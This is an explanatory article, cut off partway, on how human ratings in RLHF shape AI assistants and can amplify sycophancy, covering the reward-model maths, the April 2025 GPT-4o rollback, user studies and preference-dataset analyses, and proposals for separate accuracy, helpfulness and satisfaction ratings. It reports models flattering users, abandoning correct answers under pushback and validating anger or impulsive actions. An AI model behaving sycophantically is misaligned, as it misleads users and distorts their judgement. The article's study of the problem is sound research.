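# Separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness, bias and satisfaction in training AI assistants

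## How ratings train an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that generate text a word or part of a word at a time. Their developers train them further to answer questions and carry out requests. In part of that training, people judge how good the model's answers are, and the developer uses many thousands of these judgements to change what the model writes. Researchers call this technique reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

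Raters usually give a single overall approval score, which may be a thumbs-up, a satisfaction rating, or a choice of one answer over another. Because an answer may win approval by agreeing with the rater, some researchers propose asking separately whether it is accurate, whether it is helpful, whether it is biased, and whether the rater liked it. Whether separate questions would work better depends on how training uses the ratings.

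### From a rating to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sets out the textbook recipe in three steps. First, the developer trains a language model on example requests and answers, so that it responds to a question instead of merely continuing the text. Next, the developer collects ratings of the model's answers and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. Finally, the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Researchers call the model being adjusted the policy. The base policy is the model before this last step, so it can already hold a conversation.

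OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT is the standard example. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each request. Each ranking produced many pairwise comparisons, from six for four answers to 36 for nine. The reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 requests. The last step used about 31,000 requests and no human labels. The policy wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm shifted the policy towards high-scoring answers. In this step, the contractors' judgement reached the policy only through the reward model, which scored answers that no person had read.

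Developers have since added many stages to this recipe. For mathematics and code, they often replace the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is right. For other requests, they often replace the human rater with an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers. Lambert says leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Such data matters most for qualities that no program can check.

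Ratings come in several formats. Raters can judge a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or on a 1-to-5 scale. In Lambert's example scale, a 5 means "correct, clear, and notably helpful" and a 1 means "incorrect or unhelpful", so a false answer and a true but useless one can both get a 1. In the most common format, raters choose between two answers, and sometimes also rate how strongly they prefer the winner. Developers often discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. They can also turn scale ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer to a request with a lower-rated one.

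A rating may come from a user, who asked the question, or from an annotator, whom the developer pays to judge answers by written instructions. Users know what they wanted, but they may also have a stake in hearing that they are right. Annotators usually have no such stake, but they have to guess the purpose of the request. Lambert, crediting the researcher John Schulman, lists as an open question whether the person who writes a request should also judge the answers, since separating the roles might avoid sycophancy. But separate roles are awkward in a long conversation because the writer has to wait for someone else's verdict before continuing.

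### The Bradley-Terry formula

A comparison records which answer won and nothing else. To get a number out of it, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores determines how often a rater will prefer one answer to the other:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

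Here x is the request, including any earlier conversation, and y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it. The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", so the left-hand side is the probability that a rater picks y₁. r(x, y) is the score, or reward, of answer y to request x. σ converts any number t into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is a constant, about 2.718. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being picked. A gap of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of three points gives it a 95% chance.

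Nobody can observe r directly, so the reward model estimates it. Developers typically build the reward model by copying the language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. For each comparison, the training procedure computes a loss, −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), and adjusts the reward model to reduce it. The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, but 1.31 when it scores the chosen answer one point below, so the correction is larger in the second case.

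This formula depends only on the differences between rewards. Adding ten points to every answer's reward would leave every probability unchanged, so a high reward means that an answer is better than other answers to the same request, not that it is good. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer may even be wrong, because a rater can prefer one of two wrong answers. The formula also doesn't specify what the rater was judging. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the reward as standing for whatever aspects of the response the rater happened to use. If raters weighed correctness, clarity and tone, the reward model learns a blend of the three in unrecorded proportions.

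Instructions to annotators can change how much each quality counts in a rating. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. In that evaluation, annotators also scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it made up facts or ignored the instruction. The reward model learned from the annotators' rankings of answers instead.

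### Training towards the reward

In the last step the developer looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for distance from the base policy. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, with π₀ for the base policy, the developer maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The symbol π stands for the policy, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to request x. E is the average over the answers that π writes. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are: the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy behaves exactly like the base policy, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the base policy rarely gave. The number β is the optimisation pressure. A large β makes the penalty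 small and lets the policy chase reward. (Many other texts, Lambert's included, write β where this formula has 1/β, so that a large β there keeps the policy close to its start.)

The penalty exists because the reward model is only an estimate, trained on a limited set of answers, and its scores become unreliable for text unlike those answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason for keeping the policy close to its starting point, and adds that the penalty preserves variety and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

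This objective has an exact solution, at least on paper, and training algorithms approximate it:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π* is the best policy and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training thus reweights answers that the base policy could already give. Suppose the base policy gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and the reward model scores B one point higher. The trained policy then gives B about 40% of the time with β = 1 and about 83% of the time with β = 3. A modest but consistent preference in the ratings can become the policy's usual behaviour if the developer sets β high enough.

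A developer can also use the reward model without retraining the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the base policy generates N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Increasing N has a similar effect to increasing β.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution above can be reversed to calculate, from a policy and its base policy, the reward for which that policy would be optimal. This reward is (1/β) · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) plus a term that depends only on the request. That term is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with each measured against the base policy. DPO is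 simpler to run, but it learns from the same comparisons, including whatever raters mixed into them.

### Four qualities of one answer

Suppose a town is about to vote on closing its high street to cars. A resident tells an assistant that she is leaning towards yes and asks for half a page to help her decide. The assistant compliments her on taking the vote so seriously, then lists four arguments for closing the street and none against. Its only factual error is saying that the vote is on Friday, when it is on Thursday. She enjoys the answer and presses thumbs-up.

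An answer is accurate if its factual claims are true, whatever the rater thinks of it. The answer here contains an error that the resident cannot detect just by reading it. Accuracy also differs from honesty, which depends on whether the model's statements match its "beliefs". Ouyang and colleagues could not inspect those beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead.

Bias here means one-sided treatment of a contested question, though machine-learning papers also use the word for stereotypes about social groups. Correcting the date would make the resident's answer fully accurate but no less biased. A summary could also be even-handed and still give the wrong date.

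Helpfulness is how well the answer serves the user's purpose. The resident wanted to make up her mind, but the answer gives only the arguments for closing the street. If she had asked for notes for a speech in favour of closing it, the same four arguments would have served her well. An annotator who sees only the request has to infer the user's purpose, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may have misjudged what users intended.

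Satisfaction is how much the user liked the answer or the conversation, and here it was high. Removing the compliment and adding the arguments against would make the answer less biased and more helpful, though she might well like it less. Her thumbs-up would enter the training data as a single positive label, with no record of the missing arguments or the wrong date.

### When agreement is sycophancy

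Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or deferring to a user when the facts or sound judgement call for correcting them. Calling a person sycophantic implies a motive, usually personal gain, but for a language model the word describes a pattern in the output and need not imply intention.

One form of sycophancy is giving up a correct answer under pushback. If the assistant had given the right date and the resident had replied that she was sure it was Friday, a sycophantic assistant would have apologised and agreed. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) calls it factual sycophancy when a model first corrects a verifiably false claim and then accepts it. The user does not have to offer a rival claim. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) lists simply asking "Are you sure?" among the common ways of testing for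 sycophancy.

Another form is echoing a stated opinion. The resident says she favours closing the street, and an assistant that had been neutral says it does too. Such a reply may contain no false statement, but a neighbour with the opposite view might receive the opposite endorsement. Researchers often test for this with persona prompts, which describe a user's background or views, and check whether the model's answers shift to match. It is harder to say when this becomes a fault, because some adaptation to the user is ordinary personalisation. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) concedes that calling such mirroring "excessive" depends on a normative judgement.

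The remaining form concerns the user's conduct or self-image. If the resident mentions that she has been tearing down the other side's posters, a sycophantic assistant might praise her commitment. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) adopts a definition of social sycophancy as excessively preserving a user's positive self-image. This can involve affirming the user's feelings, siding with the user in a moral conflict, hedging when clear guidance is called for, or accepting a flawed assumption in the user's framing of the problem.

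Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy in any of these forms. For factual questions, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim, and genuine agreement as repeating a true one. The paper counts only cases in which the model correctly answers a neutral version of the question, so that ignorance is not mistaken for sycophancy. Changing an answer can also be legitimate. If the resident had pasted in a council notice moving the vote to Friday, the assistant should have changed the date. *BASIL* (2025) warns that tests that only count changed answers can mistake such rational updating for sycophancy.

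Researchers disagree on how broadly to define sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues count only the endorsement of a false stance, which suits a mathematical treatment. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) does not require a factual error. It applies the label when a user gives a cue, such as a belief or a wish for reassurance, and the response shifts towards it in a way that damages the answer's epistemic integrity, for example by dropping a needed caveat or leaving out relevant alternatives. Warmth and empathy alone do not qualify. Under this wider definition, an answer can be sycophantic even if a rater checks every factual claim in it and finds them all true.

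## What a single approval score rewards

When a user holds a false belief, an assistant can agree with it or correct it. Training on an approval score makes agreement more common if the base policy's answers that agree tend to get a higher reward than those that correct. Shapira and colleagues prove this for the idealised training objective, mostly by rearranging the formula for the best policy.

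### When training raises sycophancy

Suppose the resident tells the assistant that the vote on the high street is on Friday, when it is on Thursday, and asks where to go. Let A(x, y) be 1 if answer y accepts Friday and 0 if it gives the right day. The average of A over a policy's answers is the share that agree with her.

The best policy π* gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(β·r) and divided by Z. Write E₀ for an average over the base policy's answers and E* for an average over the trained policy's answers. The trained policy's share of agreeing answers is

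E*[A] = E₀[ A · e^(β·r) ] / Z, where Z = E₀[ e^(β·r) ]

Subtracting the base policy's share, E₀[A], gives the change due to training:

E*[A] − E₀[A] = ( E₀[ A · e^(β·r) ] − E₀[A] · E₀[ e^(β·r) ] ) / Z = Cov₀( A, e^(β·r) ) / Z

Cov₀ is the covariance of the two quantities over the base policy's answers. It is positive if agreeing answers tend to have a larger e^(β·r) than correcting ones, and negative if they tend to have a smaller one. Because Z is always positive, agreement rises when the covariance is positive and falls when it is negative.

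Because A is either 0 or 1, the result has a simpler form. Let p be the share of the base policy's answers that agree, m₁ the average of e^(β·r) among those answers, and m₀ the average among the answers that correct her. Then

E*[A] − E₀[A] = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

As an example with invented numbers, suppose half the base policy's answers accept Friday. The reward model scores each of these at 0.8 and each correction at 0.6, and β is 5. Then m₁ is e⁴, about 54.6, m₀ is e³, about 20.1, and Z is their average, about 37.3. The change is 0.25 × 34.5 / 37.3, or about 0.23, so agreement rises from 50% to 73%. Training produces this rise from only a slight preference among raters. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.2 means that they prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time.

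The same formula gives the trained policy's share of agreeing answers for other values:

| Optimisation pressure β | Base policy agrees 50%, agreeing scores 0.2 higher | Base policy agrees 2%, agreeing scores 0.2 higher | Base policy agrees 50%, correcting scores 0.2 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 2% | 45% |
| 5 | 73% | 5% | 27% |
| 10 | 88% | 13% | 12% |
| 20 | 98% | 53% | 2% |

If correcting scores higher, the same training reduces sycophancy. The effect also depends on the base policy. Shapira and colleagues note that p(1 − p) is close to zero when that policy is confident of the fact whatever the user believes, and they conclude that this effectively removes the effect. The third column suggests that a policy that rarely agrees is safe under moderate pressure, but that very strong pressure can still make agreement common.

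When β is small, only the average rewards matter. If agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, agreement rises. When β is larger, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every correction scores 0.6, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.4 and the tenth scores 1.2, perhaps because it is unusually charming. Agreeing answers then average 0.48. Starting from 50%, agreement falls to 48% at β = 1 but rises to 70% at β = 5. A developer who checked only the average rewards would wrongly expect agreement to fall at β = 5.

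Best-of-N sampling behaves similarly, but only an answer's rank among the base policy's answers matters, not the size of its score. As N grows, the selected answer is more likely to come from the top of the ranking, so sycophancy rises if agreeing answers are overrepresented there.

### Where the reward gap comes from

Training can enlarge a preference for agreement only if the reward already favors agreement. A reward model trained on comparisons learns this preference from raters, when they choose between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. Comparisons between two answers that both agree, or both correct, cannot teach the model to score one kind above the other.

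For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and average this over all such pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the reward favours agreement on average exactly when this number is positive. A few corrections that raters strongly prefer can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth the correction is so clear that it wins 95% of the time. The average log-odds is then about −0.11, so the reward favours correction on average.

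A reward model that favours agreement leans towards whatever each user believes, so it doesn't have to favour either side of a debate. It could learn to do this from data in which half the users support closing the high street and half oppose it, so balancing the opinions in the data would not remove the problem.

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters might prefer agreement to truth. A rater may like an answer that seems supportive, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may share the mistake and think the agreeing answer is correct. They conjecture that if the second explanation accounts for much of the gap, the gap should be largest when users rate answers to their own requests, as with a thumbs-up, but they do not test this.

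The researchers tested whether reward models favour agreement in practice. They took factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken belief or a challenge, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models then scored the answers. Agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and correcting answers scored at least as high on the rest, so these reward models do not consistently favour agreement. The researchers had instructed a model to write each kind of answer, so the answers may differ from those that a policy would give unprompted.

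The direction of the gap also predicted the effect of stronger optimisation. In best-of-N sampling, a larger N increased sycophancy on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher and reduced it on the others. This supports the mechanism, though the mathematics assumes unlimited rating data and perfect training, which no developer has.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28 because it had made the model markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

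OpenAI says it was training on several reward signals, not a single score. They covered whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its written rules for the model, and whether users liked them. Their relative weights shape the trained model. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI still considers this signal useful in many cases, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

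This is a developer's early assessment of its own mistake, not a controlled test of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent information, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks several of them may have contributed to the sycophancy. Neither of its two posts gives measurements of sycophancy from before and after the update, so it is unknown how much of the problem came from the thumbs data.

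User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Before launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and compared it with the existing version on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results favoured the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the standard pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision. If user approval helped to train a model, testing the model on user approval is unlikely to expose a fault that users enjoy.

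In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post earlier the same week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would instead give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction might catch advice that users later regret, but it still measures whether users are pleased. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, went further and called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

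### How users rate an assistant that disagrees

Experiments can show more directly what users approve of. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas by changing its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The "objective" persona had to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. The "soft-sycophantic" persona was supportive and criticised only gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" persona put agreement first, even at the expense of the facts. The baseline had no extra instructions.

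The four personas had about the same general knowledge, all scoring between 53% and 54% on a test without any pressure from a user. But when a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the objective persona's final answers were right 81.9% of the time, against 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the soft-sycophantic persona and 8.7% for the hard-sycophantic one.

Naveed and Fain then ran two studies with people, randomly assigning each participant to one persona. In one, 200 participants discussed three policy questions with the assistant, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. In the other, 198 participants wrote emails and revised them using the assistant's feedback.

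After the policy discussions, participants gave the objective persona the lowest ratings. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. Its ratings were statistically significantly lower than those of all three other personas for respect and satisfaction, and than those of the baseline for trust.

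Neither sycophantic persona, however, scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of the three measures. Naveed and Fain suggest this may be because the baseline was already quite sycophantic. On three sets of questions in which a user stated an opinion, it gave the answer matching that opinion 72–80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Whatever the reason, a developer relying on satisfaction ratings would have penalised the most reliable of the four assistants and made little distinction between one that ended up right 60% of the time and one that was right 9% of the time.

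Despite the lower ratings, an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final drafts in the email study. In the policy discussions, participants changed their stated opinion at about the same rate with every persona. But they became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% for the baseline, although the overall evidence for this effect was weaker. Becoming less sure may sometimes be the right result of a good discussion, but a user might not enjoy it.

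Naveed and Fain caution that they did not vary tone and agreement separately. The sycophantic personas were both warmer and more agreeable, so participants may have disliked how the objective persona disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. The study also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so no participant had to choose between a pleasant wrong answer and an unwelcome right one.

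Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, did separate tone from agreement. Their three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, were all about conflicts between people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where an online community had judged them in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or sided with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an assistant that either affirmed or challenged them.

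Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9–15% higher in quality. When the advice came from the assistant, they also trusted its competence and integrity more and were about 13% more inclined to return with similar questions. One of the experiments made replies either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Agreement significantly affected the quality ratings and people's willingness to return, but this difference in style did not. Tone therefore cannot explain the whole preference for sycophantic answers, at least in advice about conflicts.

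The answers that people rated highly also changed their judgement. Participants who received them became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In their comments, they often called the sycophantic assistant "objective", "fair" or "honest". Asking users about bias may therefore not be enough to solve the problem, because these users appear to have taken agreement as a sign of balance.

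Cheng and colleagues compared affirming replies with disapproving ones, without a neutral version, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The gap in ratings may therefore reflect dislike of criticism as much as enjoyment of praise. A reward model would learn to favour the affirming answer either way.

### What preference datasets reward

These experiments deliberately compared agreement with disagreement. In the comparisons that developers collect, the two answers may differ in many other ways, and agreement may hardly affect the choice. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) were the first to examine this in detail, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 review 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic and record which answer in each pair showed more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness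 or empathy. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the human rater's choice.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer a rater would prefer, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also raised the chance that a rater would prefer an answer. No single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points. That is close to the effect in the invented example, where raters chose the agreeing answer 55% of the time rather than 50%.

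Training on such preferences increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. Sharma and colleagues found this when they optimised answers more strongly against the reward model for Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model. They also made a "non-sycophantic" version of this reward model by adding a user request for truthful answers to each conversation. Answers selected with this version were more truthful, so the original reward model evidently held some information about truth that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

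Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta have since studied whether raters still prefer agreement when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analyses three datasets of human choices, including the Anthropic one. An LLM judge rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and separately labelled the user's claim with categories such as valid, invalid or contested. The judge's verdict on whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three human labellers in 92% of 299 checked examples.

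For each dataset, they calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two, minus how often it was the less agreeable. The table gives this gap in percentage points, for all comparisons and for two kinds of claim.

| Dataset | Who chose | All comparisons | User makes a valid factual claim | User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers, answering as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
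| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are modest, and in every dataset the most common result was that both answers were equally agreeable. Part of the preference for agreeable answers is harmless, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that raters generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them.

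That conclusion needs some care, because training can amplify a modest gap. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. These figures cover every kind of claim, so they don't measure how often raters endorse false beliefs. But even harmless comparisons could do damage because, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge, a reward model trained on many answers that correctly agree with the user may learn to reward agreement in general.

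The differences between the datasets matter more for the design of ratings. Chatbot Arena's ratings are the closest to a thumbs-up, because users judge answers to their own questions. It also has the largest gap in the table, on moral and interpersonal claims where the user was wrong. On the same kind of claim, annotators for Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values, slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. This pattern fits the conjecture that people reward agreement more when they wrote the request, but it does not prove the conjecture. The datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions, and HH-RLHF shows only a small gap on these claims even though its crowdworkers played the part of the user.

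### Sycophancy before preference training

If ratings were the main source of sycophancy, a model should show little of it before training on them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this in three families of small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of training. Yang and colleagues measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer under pushback, echoed a user's stated opinion, or was socially sycophantic when giving advice.

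Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. The covariance formula treats the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, as the base policy. On every test, the models' sycophancy scores after that stage were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five.

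Later training stages that don't use human ratings could also increase sycophancy. OLMo 3 echoed users' opinions 72% of the time after its initial training on general text, 80% after fine-tuning on examples, 82% after preference training, and 93.5% after a last stage that used rewards a program could verify. So replacing human approval with automatic checks does not guarantee a less sycophantic model.

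The 92% figure slightly overstates the importance of the earlier stages. It is the lowest of the nine ratios and comes from the opinion test. A model that ignored the user's views would score about 50% on that test, so part of every score isn't sycophancy. If we count only the part above 50%, the ratio falls to 83%, but the broad finding still holds.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. In each model's internal activity, they identified a pattern that distinguished answers agreeing with the user from answers disagreeing, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Supervised fine-tuning examples activated it about as strongly as preference training examples, but there were 7 to 43 times as many of them. In the preference data, the chosen answers activated the pattern more than the rejected ones in all three model families. The preference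 data therefore leaned towards agreement, which the covariance condition requires for sycophancy to grow, but the benchmark scores often did not rise. These measurements are correlations, so they cannot establish which data made the models sycophantic.

Human ratings may also have influenced the open models earlier, during fine-tuning. A sizable portion of the example answers came from other AI models that had already been through preference training. If those models had learned from ratings to agree too readily, the open models could have learned to do the same from their answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this, because the training recipes of the larger models are secret.

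The preference data for these three families also probably don't resemble users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The families learned from stored pairs of chosen and rejected answers, whereas ChatGPT users rate single answers in the middle of their own conversations. A user who presses thumbs-up may have just been told that she was right in an argument with her sister, while an annotator or LLM judge comparing stored answers has no such stake. Yang and colleagues tested no stage trained on live user feedback, so their result is good evidence that sycophancy can become established without such feedback, but little evidence of how much more the feedback would add.

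### How much better ratings could change

Better ratings might help by no longer rewarding agreement with false beliefs, or they could go further and reward correction. For example, suppose that after supervised fine-tuning a policy agrees with a false belief 80% of the time, and that β is 5. If agreeing scores 0.2 higher than correcting, training raises agreement to 92%. If the two score the same, agreement stays at 80%. If correcting scores 0.2 higher, agreement falls to 60%.

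The first kind of improvement would have achieved little for the three open families. Ratings that were neutral about agreement could only have prevented what preference training added, which was nothing in five of the nine comparisons and at most about seven percentage points in the others. An assistant trained directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might benefit more. The GPT-4o episode and the Chatbot Arena data both suggest this, but neither provides a number for a comparable estimate.

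The second kind has no such limit, since training can make a policy less sycophantic than it was at the start. Shapira and colleagues saw this on the questions where their reward models favoured correction. Training can do this only if the base policy sometimes gives the correction.

Ratings also have limited influence on how a model behaves after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 finished models and found that inserting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A developer could collect ratings of answers written with such profiles present, but ratings of answers to isolated questions may not carry over to these cases.

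Most of the possible gain therefore depends on raters rewarding corrections that users may not welcome. Asking raters about accuracy separately from satisfaction lets them do this. It will not help if the rater shares the user's mistake. A rater who also thinks the vote is on Friday will mark the wrong day as accurate.

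## Proposals for separate ratings

A thumbs-down does not record what was wrong with an answer. The user may have spotted a false claim, or may have disliked being corrected. Researchers have tried several ways to recover the reason. Some ask the same rater several questions, while others give each question to whoever is best placed to answer it. Raters can also wait to see an answer's consequences before judging it, or judge it against individual rules or one sentence at a time. In recent work, an LLM judge often replaces the human rater.

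*Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (Parris, 2026) is a conceptual argument, with no experiments. Raters may mark an answer down because it is false, because it came slowly or because it admitted uncertainty, and a single score does not show which. Parris calls this loss of information semantic reward collapse, and suggests that training on such a score may teach a model to hide its uncertainty instead of making fewer mistakes, much as a hospital can raise patient satisfaction while its diagnoses become less accurate. Parris proposes four separate rewards, for factual quality, practical usefulness, format and openness about uncertainty. The paper offers no rating questions or scales, only predictions for others to test, such as that a model trained this way would express confidence that better matches its accuracy.

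According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), "quality" has several dimensions, and the one that dominates a rating may depend on what the rater notices at that moment. In one dataset, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. If raters are told which quality to judge, they at least know what to look for. This won't help with routine greetings or boilerplate replies, about which raters may have no real opinion.

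### Several questions for one rater

The chip company NVIDIA, which also trains language models, published a detailed rating form in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). About 200 annotators in the United States used it to score answers on five qualities, each from 0 to 4. The guidelines describe every point on each scale. The table paraphrases the questions and the descriptions of the lowest and highest scores.

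| Quality | What the annotator judges | 0 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the answer is overall | Misses the essence of what the user wanted | Fully matches the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Whether the answer sticks to facts, makes no mistakes and covers everything in the instruction | Everything is wrong, or the answer does not attempt the task | Completely correct, with nothing necessary missing |
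| Coherence | Whether the answer is clear, consistent and free of repetition | Incomprehensible | Perfectly clear throughout |
| Complexity | How sophisticated the language is | A child could understand it | An expert could have written it |
| Verbosity | How long-winded the answer is for this request | As concise as possible | Particularly lengthy or detailed |

Wang and colleagues use ratings of complexity and verbosity on a scale from 0 to 4, where a higher score does not mean a better answer. They included complexity because people tend to trust experts more, and verbosity because raters often prefer longer answers. A model trained on overall preference can therefore learn to add length without adding substance. A reward model trained with a separate verbosity score can learn to distinguish length from quality.

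Annotators scored each answer on its own instead of comparing it with others. This suits large collections because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of answers. Before starting, annotators took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers.

HelpSteer's correctness question covers completeness as well as accuracy. One example in the guidelines is a request for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. An answer that only copied the passage's first sentence got 1 out of 4 for correctness, although it contradicted nothing in the passage. Similarly, the answer that gave the resident the wrong date and only one side of the argument would lose correctness points for both faults, and the score would not show how many points each fault lost. HelpSteer has no question about bias or about whether the user liked the answer.

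For a second dataset, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) kept the five questions but had at least three annotators score each answer, adding two more when the first three disagreed strongly about helpfulness. Each annotator also scored two answers to the same request one after the other, which made the scores easier to calibrate. The reward models trained on this dataset output five numbers instead of one, although the annotators' scores for correctness and helpfulness were very closely correlated. The researchers removed requests that contained code because the annotators had no programming expertise and so couldn't judge whether the code was correct.

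*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) proposes a similar separation for testing finished models rather than for training them. It recommends that sycophancy tests measure agreement, correctness and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) separately. Otherwise a test may count politeness as endorsement of a false claim.

### Different raters for different questions

Users know whether they liked an answer, and often whether it served their purpose. They may struggle to check its facts, since many asked because they did not know the answer. A developer can therefore ask users to rate satisfaction, and ask annotators or experts who have sources available to rate accuracy.

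*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes a small evaluation that used separate ratings of trust and accuracy for Sparrow, an experimental DeepMind assistant that could search the web. Participants held 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with an earlier model that could not search. After each conversation, they answered the question "How trustworthy did you find the AI?" on a seven-point scale. Some of the researchers then checked the factual claims against outside sources and rated them false, mostly false, unsure, mostly true or true. They ignored whether the answer was helpful and skipped small talk.

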